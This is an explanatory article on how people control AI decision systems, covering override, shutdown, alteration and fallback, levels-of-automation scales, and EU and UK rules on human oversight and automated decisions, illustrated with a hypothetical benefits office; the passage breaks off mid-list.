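# Human control of AI decision systems: levels of automation, override, shutdown and fallback plans

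## What it means for people to control an AI decision system

An AI decision system is software that makes, recommends or materially shapes decisions about people or about an organisation's operations. Governments use these systems to settle benefit claims and set levels of care, banks use them to refuse or price loans, employers use them to sort applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. How much control people keep depends partly on how much of the task the system does, which engineers rate with scales of automation. It also depends on whether people can reject the system's output, switch it off, change it, and get the work done without it.

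In a hypothetical benefits office that handles 1,000 claims a day, a system recommends granting or refusing each claim, and a caseworker signs the decision. On a typical day, 50 recommendations are wrong, meaning that the rules, properly applied, would give the opposite result. The office has ten caseworkers, each with six hours a day for casework, which allows 3.6 minutes per claim. Each caseworker signs 100 decisions a day. About five of those involve a wrong recommendation, and nothing on the screen shows which five.

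The company that developed the office's system and sells it is the provider, and the office is the deployer. Both terms come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, so an agency that builds software for itself can be both. The caseworkers and their supervisors are operators, meaning people at the deployer who run or supervise the system or review its outputs. The Act uses "operator" differently, to mean providers, deployers, importers and other businesses rather than the individual staff who work with the system.

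The remaining party is the claimant, the person affected by the decision. RTR, the Austrian telecoms and media regulator, notes that the Act mentions "affected persons" but does not list them as actors. A claimant can ask for a review or an appeal, usually after the decision has taken effect, but has none of the powers described below.

### Four powers that "control" runs together

Definitions of human oversight tend to group very different acts together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. Its examples of intervening include correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. These are all forms of control, but in most organisations different people have the authority to carry them out. An assessor who asks only whether "a human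 can intervene" will therefore not learn which interventions are possible or who can make them.

It is safer to ask about four powers separately. Override means setting aside, replacing or reversing one output, as when a caseworker grants a claim that the system recommended refusing. Stop means halting the whole system or one of its functions, as when a supervisor turns off all recommendations on housing claims. Alteration means making a lasting change to what the system does, such as introducing a new threshold, rule or model version. Fallback means that the office has a procedure and enough people to keep deciding claims without the system.

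Overriding an AI system's decision changes the outcome of one case but not the rules the system applies to others. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers had the authority to change a classification. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, reports that workloads were excessive, guidance was unclear, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Even without these obstacles, each override would have changed only one job seeker's category, and the algorithm would have sorted the next person by the same rules.

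Another of the EDPS's cases concerns Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group of experts, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Australia has the reverse case, a system that its owner can alter but its staff cannot override. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the national auditor (ANAO), describes the Integrated Assessment Tool as a rules-based algorithm that classifies older people into funding levels for care. Whether the tool is artificial intelligence, which the health department denies, matters little for questions of control, and the EDPS also counts systems built on fixed rules as automated decision-making. HelloCare (2025) reported that official guidance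 of May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had buttons for doing so. The override ended on 1 November 2025. According to evidence at a Senate hearing, covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the decision to remove it was made before the 2024–25 budget, and so before the guidance was issued.

The department kept changing the algorithm, using more than 200,000 completed assessments. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026), which covers the Ombudsman's investigation, reports that aged-care assessors have no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judge clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let officials substitute their own decision. The department "noted" the recommendation, and the government expects a review route for exceptional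 circumstances to open in January 2027. The investigation did not establish how often the tool gets a case wrong, so it provides little evidence of how much harm the lack of an override causes.

Older people can already ask for a review, and some succeed. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the 224 decisions they either upheld or changed. This figure should not be read as the tool's error rate, because people with strong grievances are the most likely to apply and persist. It does suggest that some results were open to correction, but the assessor who met the person was not allowed to correct them.

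The power to stop a system can be useless without a fallback. A pilot can disconnect an autopilot in a moment, but someone must then fly the aeroplane. In the benefits office, a supervisor who turns the system off at ten in the morning prevents the rest of the day's wrong recommendations but leaves ten people to decide most of 1,000 claims from scratch.

People can also have a fallback but lack permission to use it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) includes a one-sentence anecdote about an unnamed automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators evidently believed they could run the process by hand, but they weren't allowed to.

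People can formally hold any of the four powers and still be unable to use it. Gaube and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough causal influence to carry it out. Australia's assessors lack that influence. Understanding was the problem for pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system called MCAS sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS attributes the pilots' struggle to override it to limited transparency and inadequate training. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Gaube and colleagues use the term "illusion of human control" for cases where an organisation gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

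### Where the idea came from

Much of the thinking about human control began in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, well before anyone applied it to welfare claims. Engineers there developed supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process from moment to moment while a person sets its targets, watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge's paper is the classic account of why this division of labour, which looks sensible, often is not.

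She starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These are usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades with disuse. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching the machine may therefore perform like an inexperienced one. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do so. The machine has presumably failed because something unusual is happening, so the operator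 needs more skill than average despite having had less practice.

Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". The organisation installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The monitor can at most judge whether the results seem acceptable, and it is hard to see why human judgement would be good enough for that if it was too poor to make the decisions.

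She suggests that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She also says automatic systems should fail in obvious ways. Where a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She describes it as perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

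Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own, and it concerns processes that can run out of control in minutes or seconds. A benefits claim can wait until the afternoon. She also concludes that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, which ought to favour caseworkers over pilots, but at 3.6 minutes a claim the office loses much of that advantage. Her point about fading skill applies fully to the office, because a caseworker who has not decided a claim unaided for two years is in much the same position as a plant operator who has only watched.

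Factory machinery contributed a blunter form of control, the emergency stop, a button within reach that anyone can press to halt dangerous motion. This works only if the machine is safe once stopped, as a lathe is. An aircraft in flight is not, and Bainbridge points out that the crew or the automatics must stabilise it rather than shut it down. A benefits system falls between the two, because halting it prevents wrong refusals but also leaves people waiting for money they may need that week.

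Public law adds that officials must decide for themselves. When a statute gives an official discretion, meaning the legal freedom to choose between outcomes on the merits of the case, the official may not simply adopt somebody else's answer. Software can weaken this duty in practice without any change in the law. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. That alone does not prove they had stopped deciding for themselves, since a good recommendation deserves to be followed. Establishing whether they had would require testing how reviewers behave when the tool is wrong.

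Legislators can also remove officials' discretion entirely. According to emails from October 2025 in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), Australia's aged-care officials legally make the decision but must follow prescribed methods. An official's name on a decision is therefore weak evidence that the official was free to decide otherwise.

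### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act turns several of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III of the Act lists those uses, including judging eligibility for public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current text on human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and must supply them in such a way that the people assigned to oversight are able:

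- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

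A safe state is a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm. The article qualifies all five abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate", so what it requires of a given system is open to argument. For remote biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

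The list covers only two of the four powers, override and stop, and three of its five items concern the understanding a person needs to use either one well. It does not require that the deployer be able to alter the system, and it does not mention a fallback. The right to leave the system aside "in any particular situation" comes closest to a fallback, but a caseworker's ability to process one claim by hand does not mean that the office could process 1,000 that way.

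Article 14 also divides oversight between the two organisations. The provider builds some measures into the system before sale, where that is technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. A system may rely on either kind or both. For the benefits office, the provider would build in the button that replaces a recommendation, while the office would apply a rule that a second caseworker reads every refusal. This division is awkward because the provider settles both sets of measures before the system reaches the market, when it may not know that the buyer's staff will have 3.6 minutes a claim.

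The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not require that they have time to review a case, unless "support" includes it, and deployers remain free to organise their own resources. A deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. It must suspend a system when it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An office could therefore be legally required to stop using a system, but neither article ensures that it can carry on its work afterwards.

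None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of an Annex III use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already in service by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the invented benefits office is in the EU and installs its system in 2028, Article 14 covers the system from the first day. If it installs the same system in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change its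 design, it has until August 2030 to comply.

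## Rating how much of the work is automated

To judge whether caseworkers control the benefits system, an assessor first needs to know how much of the work the system does. The word "automated" is too broad to show this, because it covers both a program that lists a claimant's payslips and one that refuses the claim. Engineers had the same problem with remotely controlled machines, and a scale from the 1970s is still the usual starting point for rating automation.

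Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, printed a condensed version in its 2003 human factors design standard. The levels in that version are listed below, numbered from the lowest.

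| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Lists every option | Choosing from the full list |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Choosing from a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or choosing something else |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Giving or withholding approval |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person objects | Objecting before the time runs out |
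| 7 | Acts, then reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if the program finds it necessary | Reading whatever report arrives |
| 10 | Acts without involving anyone | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the person chooses and the computer helps. At level 5, the computer chooses an action but waits for the person to approve it. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, so it will act even if that person is busy or absent. From level 7 upwards, the person can't block the action and learns of it afterwards or never.

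The scale doesn't account for whether an action can be undone. A level 7 system whose actions a supervisor can reverse within an hour may do less harm than a level 5 system whose approver has ten seconds to decide. A high level is therefore a reason to examine a system more closely, but not proof that it is more harmful.

For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA's standard advises against going past level 4, and it attributes this recommendation to the US National Research Council. The standard concerns aviation, but refusing somebody's benefits is arguably also risky and uncertain. The benefits office's system would stay within the limit when it suggests a refusal (level 4), but exceed it when it prints and posts the letter after a caseworker has signed (level 5). A single rating has to cover both steps, even though hardly anyone would object to a computer posting a letter.

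### Four functions, rated separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Within one system, each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In a hospital, software might flag a patient's abnormal readings, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a drug and run the pump that delivers it. Alternatively, the hospital could fully automate the diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor.

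A person who controls a later function depends on the results of the earlier ones. Suppose the benefits system cannot read one of a claimant's payslips, leaves it out and presents a tidy summary of the rest. The caseworker is free to choose, but has only the incomplete summary to go on. Under the FAA's standard, the system should show the user when data are missing, unreliable or incomplete, which is a sensible precaution. An assessor who looked only at the final decision would not think to check whether the system does this.

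In Australia's aged-care assessments, assessors gather the information and an algorithm makes the decision, so people do much of the work but have little control over the outcome.

The assessor should report all four ratings rather than a total or average, because there is no common unit for comparing a step on one function with a step on another. A system can reasonably be called more automated overall than another if it is at least as automated on every function and more automated on at least one. But neither is clearly more automated if one gathers and analyses all the information and leaves the choice to a caseworker, while the other makes the choice using information the caseworker gathered.

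### Drivers, loops and agents

The car industry has its own six-level scale, set out in the standard J3016 from the engineering body SAE. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the levels as running from level 0, where the driver controls everything, to level 5, where the car can handle any situation a human driver could. The important difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether the driver or the car must respond when the automation cannot handle a situation. At level 3, the driver may stop supervising but must take control when the car signals. At level 4, the car must reach a safe condition by itself, within the areas and weather it is designed for.

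This question is also worth asking of an office system. The software will be unable to process some claims, perhaps because the claimant has income from three countries, and the assessor should find out who receives those claims and how quickly. If the system refuses them by default, its rating on ordinary claims is irrelevant.

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the 2016 edition of J3016 excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in how the car moves. Offices have similar functions that act rarely and that staff forget to mention. For example, a fraud filter that freezes a few payments a week may be at level 7 inside a system that everyone describes as advisory.

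Policy documents more often use looser terms based on a "loop". A person "in the loop" usually has to act before anything takes effect, which corresponds to level 5 or below. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. "Over the loop" is the vaguest term, and tends to mean someone who sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its results in bulk. Usage varies widely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines "human in the loop" to include people who give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data. That includes someone who labelled old claims to train the software but never sees a live one. When a supplier offers the phrase as an assurance, the assessor should ask what happens to a case if the person in the loop does nothing.

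AI agents, which act through tools such as software and accounts with little human involvement, have prompted another set of scales. Several of these describe the user's role, such as collaborator, approver or observer. These roles are easy to understand, and "approver" closely matches level 5. Mitchell and colleagues object that such accounts of the user's shifting role miss how much mental work each role requires. Someone approving an agent's steps has to judge each one as an expert would, while keeping track of a long plan and what the agent has already done. Agents also ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

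A single role is also too coarse for a system that does many things. Suppose the benefits office has an agent that chases missing documents. It reads the file, works out what is missing, emails the claimant, and closes the claim if no reply comes within two weeks. A supervisor who approves the wording of the emails might fairly be called an approver, but nobody approves closing the claim, which amounts to refusing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. These roughly match the four functions. An assessor can rate an agent by listing every action it has permission to take and giving each its own level.

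### Does more automation have to mean less control?

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the ten levels have misled designers. They put human control and computer automation at opposite ends of one scale, so more of one always means less of the other. Shneiderman proposes rating the two separately, so that a system can be high on both. Surgical robots, for example, are highly automated and let surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. An airbag is highly automated but gives people no control, because nobody has time to intervene. A piano offers plenty of control and no automation, and a mousetrap has little of either.

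Airlines also had trouble with fixed levels. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report by an FAA working group, which found that several airlines had at first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy in their policies. But pilots turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the resulting combinations can't all be ranked in a single order. After some experience with these definitions, the airlines let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

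*Modeling Human–System Interaction* responds to critics of the 1978 scale by saying that it was never intended as guidance for designing systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of the doubts about its usefulness in design. Neither response directly answers Shneiderman's complaint, but the four-function model largely does. A surgical robot automates the execution of a movement while the surgeon still chooses where to cut, so automation is high for one function and low for another. A trade-off appears only when the two are combined into one number. Shneiderman knows the model but says its underlying message is still that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who offered it as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far, based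 mainly on the effects on human performance.

Within a single function, there is a real trade-off between automation and human control, because a refusal either waits for a caseworker or it doesn't. Shneiderman's objection is strongest against treating a level as a measure of control over the whole system. Two offices could run the same level 5 software, but only one might be able to switch it off, change its rules or manage without it.

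### A rating procedure

An assessor can combine the useful parts of these scales. Rating each type of case separately works best, because grants and refusals, or new claims and renewals, often follow different routes through the same system.

1. Follow a real case from its arrival to the moment something changes for the claimant, and divide what happens into gathering, analysing, choosing and acting.
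2. Rate each function. The ten levels work for choosing and acting. They fit the other two badly, and there it is enough to record whether a person does the work, the system does it or they share it.
3. Record what happens if the person does nothing.
4. Record the time available to object, both as the length of the window and as the working minutes that staff can give each case within it.
5. Calculate the share of cases that take effect without anyone opening them.

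The last three items are included because the level of automation alone can make human control look stronger than it is. A one-hour veto window leaves little time for each case if many cases share the hour. The figures should come from the system's logs if possible, because a manual describes what the office intended. For instance, if caseworkers can sign a batch of claims with one click, the logs may show signatures on files that nobody opened.

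Some systems change their level of automation as they run, for example by issuing decisions automatically when the queue gets long. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 of automation that adapts in this way, and found that it reliably reduced workload and brought moderate gains in performance and safety. The assessor has to rate each mode of such a system separately and find out how often the system is in it, because a system that skips human approval only on busy days may still skip it for most claims.

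### Two versions of the benefits office

In the office described so far, a caseworker confirms every decision. In a hypothetical second version, the system recommends granting 700 of the day's 1,000 claims and refusing 300. Eight caseworkers confirm the grants as before. The other two watch a screen where the refusals appear at a steady 50 an hour, and the system issues each one automatically unless somebody objects within an hour.

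| | Staff confirm each refusal | Refusals issue after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | System | System |
| Analysing it | System | System |
| Choosing | Level 4: system suggests, caseworker decides | Level 6: system's choice stands unless vetoed |
| Acting | Level 5: letter goes out on signature | Level 6: letter goes out after an hour |
| If nobody does anything | Claim waits | Claimant is refused |
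| Window for objecting | None; the claim waits | One hour |
| Working time per refusal | 3.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes if staff open every one |
| Refusals nobody opens | None, if staff open every file they sign | 100 of 300, at 3.6 minutes each |

The last row follows from the staffing. Two caseworkers with six hours each have 720 minutes a day. If they spend 3.6 minutes on each refusal, as their colleagues did before, they can open 200 of the 300. The other 100, a third of all refusals and a tenth of all claims, are sent out unread. The caseworkers could open all 300 by spending 2.4 minutes on each, but that may be less useful than reviewing 200 properly.

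About 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong. If the errors fall evenly across all claims, 15 of the day's refusals are wrong, and five of those are among the 100 that nobody opens. Even if the two caseworkers caught every error in the files they read, the office would wrongly refuse five people a day, or about 1,250 over a year of 250 working days. The confirming office has no such minimum, although it may let through just as many errors, depending on how well its caseworkers check.

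A third caseworker on the refusals screen would allow enough time to read all 300 refusals, because three people have 1,080 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per refusal. But that would leave seven people for the grants, and every claim would again get 3.6 minutes. So the automatic version saves staff time only to the extent that some refusals go out unread.

The two versions differ most when something goes wrong in the building. If a fire alarm empties the office for an hour, about 167 claims wait in the version that requires confirmation, while the automatic version sends out 50 refusals, two or three of them wrong. The assessor should also check whether the clock runs outside working hours. If it does and the office closes at five, staff have only fifteen minutes to respond to a refusal that appears at 4:45.

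Neither version is better in every respect. When staff are away, claimants in the confirming office wait longer for an answer, including those who should get money. An office could instead automate the grants, so that claimants are paid rather than refused when nobody acts, and assign all its caseworkers to the refusals. Ten caseworkers handling 300 refusals could spend 12 minutes on each. On the same assumption about errors, the office would wrongly pay about 35 claims a day, and it would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

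### What higher automation did to performance

Engineering psychologists have studied whether the degree of automation (DOA) predicts how well people work with a system. Their best-known hypothesis is the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. It holds that more automation improves results while the machine works and worsens them when it fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, by Linda Onnasch and three co-authors. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the hypothesis against critics in a 2020 paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

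The 2014 team collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Few reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results wherever versions differed significantly, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. This measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. It shows how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, but not by how much.

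People with more automation generally did better while it worked (an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but worse when it failed completely and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments). Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system and the process are doing, also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29, from 11 experiments). Reported workload tended to fall too (−0.24, from 12 experiments), although two experiments found a strong tendency for it to rise and the overall result was on the edge of statistical significance. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload in partly automated cars as mixed too.

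The team then looked at six experiments that compared automation for gathering or analysing information with automation that also helped to choose or carry out an action. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team saw the move from handling information to helping with choices or actions as the point where automation becomes risky, since people who no longer choose for themselves lose track of what is going on. The −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure what happened after a breakdown.

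According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, earlier research by Kaber and Endsley, who had their own ten-level scale, found performance best at low to intermediate levels. In one of their best arrangements, the person and computer shared the monitoring, planning and selection of options, and the person made the final decision. The 2014 team doubted that any level was safe in this sense, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. Where manual recovery matters, it advised keeping people involved in choosing and acting.

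According to slides from NASA, a transparent system can reduce the problems by supporting situation awareness. That is plausible, but the 2014 team looked for a benefit from clearer displays and did not find one, though it had too few experiments to rule one out.

The sharpest criticism came from Jamieson and Skraaning, who noted that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested the hypothesis on licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

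Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The automation was software that guided crews through test procedures, and it kept working throughout. The failure was in a valve in the plant, and good software ought to help with that. They also objected that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings currently were. The crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect. The point about the valve is strong, and it means the simulator study leaves the main claim largely untested. But evidence from professionals is still lacking, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex real work is an open question.

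Later laboratory work has mostly supported the hypothesis. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified more targets correctly when the system needed their consent or gave them a veto than when they worked manually, which fits the routine half of the hypothesis. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested the other half in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student worked out which pairs would come too close. For the others, the software itself moved the aircraft. The software missed six of 30 conflicts in both groups, and the students with only highlighting resolved those six faster.

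They were also students, but this kind of failure is closer to the benefits office's problem than a total breakdown is. The software kept working but missed particular cases without warning, much as the office's system makes 50 wrong recommendations a day.

In both versions of the office, the caseworker starts from a choice the system has already made. If managers worry that staff will forget how to decide claims, they could have the system leave out its recommendation on one claim in ten, while still gathering the records and doing the sums. This would take a lot of staff time. If deciding a claim that way took 12 minutes, the 100 claims would use up 20 of the confirming office's 60 working hours a day, and the time for each of the other 900 would fall from 3.6 minutes to 2.7.

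## Telling decision support from automated decisions

In decision support, a system informs or recommends and a person decides. An automated decision takes effect without meaningful human involvement, even if a person formally signs it. In the version of the benefits office where staff confirm every refusal, a caseworker signs each letter, either after weighing the evidence or after glancing at the recommendation. An assessor therefore can't tell from the signature alone whether the caseworker made the decision.

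The distinction matters because many legal duties begin only when no person is meaningfully involved. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, someone who receives an automated decision can usually demand human intervention, give their side, contest the result and learn about the logic behind it. Someone whose caseworker only consulted software may have a right of appeal under other laws, but does not get this set of rights. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, traces the rule to a fear that full automation harms human dignity and lets officials abdicate responsibility.

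Organisations therefore have a reason to describe their systems as support. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised the higher-risk groups more closely. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court heard the case. Palmiotto argues that most real systems assist human decisions, so laws written for full automation do not cover them. The Dutch childcare benefits system did not make the final decisions either, yet thousands of families went into debt after it rated them as risks.

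### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token human review does not exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

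Decision support is harder to tell from an automated decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

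The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a number that predicts whether someone will repay, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. On a narrower reading, only the lender would have made a decision, without knowing how the score worked, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed OQ no explanation.

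Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The prohibition applies even if nobody complains. It also applies if a bank employee signs the refusal afterwards, because the decision came earlier.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders use the scores. A score that lenders often depart from might not count as a decision. It is also unclear how far the judgment applies within a single organisation. The court was worried about a gap between three parties, which does not exist at the benefits office because the office both runs the system and signs the letters. But the court's central reasoning, that a score with a determining role is a decision, would apply equally to the office's recommendations.

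An assessor applying that reasoning should be careful with the phrase "almost all cases", because a caseworker can follow the system that often without handing over the decision. About 950 of the 1,000 daily recommendations from the office's system are correct. A perfect caseworker would follow those 950, while one who has handed over the decision and signs everything would follow all 1,000.

The judgment still stands, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22, so an assessor should work from the current text.

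### What counts as preparation under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system's high-risk status depends on what the provider intends it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement has no effect on whether that purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a provider can't avoid the category by requiring a person to approve each output. Human oversight under Article 14 is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

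Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list. The provider must show that the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

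Under the draft, output that informs an official can count as preparation only if it is general. A tool that lists the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines may qualify, but one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case doesn't. The draft applies this to several tools that a benefits office might use:

| Tool | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
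| Flags possible fraud, after which an official investigates | High-risk |
| Answers an official's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
| Supplies facts about the applicant, such as age | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the official must also review | Exempt |
| Translates applications | Exempt |
| Suggests which official should handle an application | Outside the category |

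The draft's treatment of fraud flags answers defences like the Home Office's, because the flag determines who faces delay, suspension or closer scrutiny even though an official takes over afterwards. The draft also assesses components together when their joint output materially influences a decision, which prevents a provider from splitting one system into parts that look harmless.

The exemption for summaries is less convincing. It assumes that the official will review the relevant information in the underlying reports, but the provider classifies the system before it reaches the market. A caseworker who has 3.6 minutes per claim may read only the summary, and anything missing from it will then not affect the decision. An assessor should check the logs to see whether staff open the original documents.

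The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), there is no formal timetable for adopting it, and even the final version won't be binding. The duties themselves take effect in December 2027 for uses such as benefits.

### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, are not retroactive, and turn a general prohibition with exceptions into permission with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which would matter to an office that handles sickness benefits.

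The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what it takes this to mean in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
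- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
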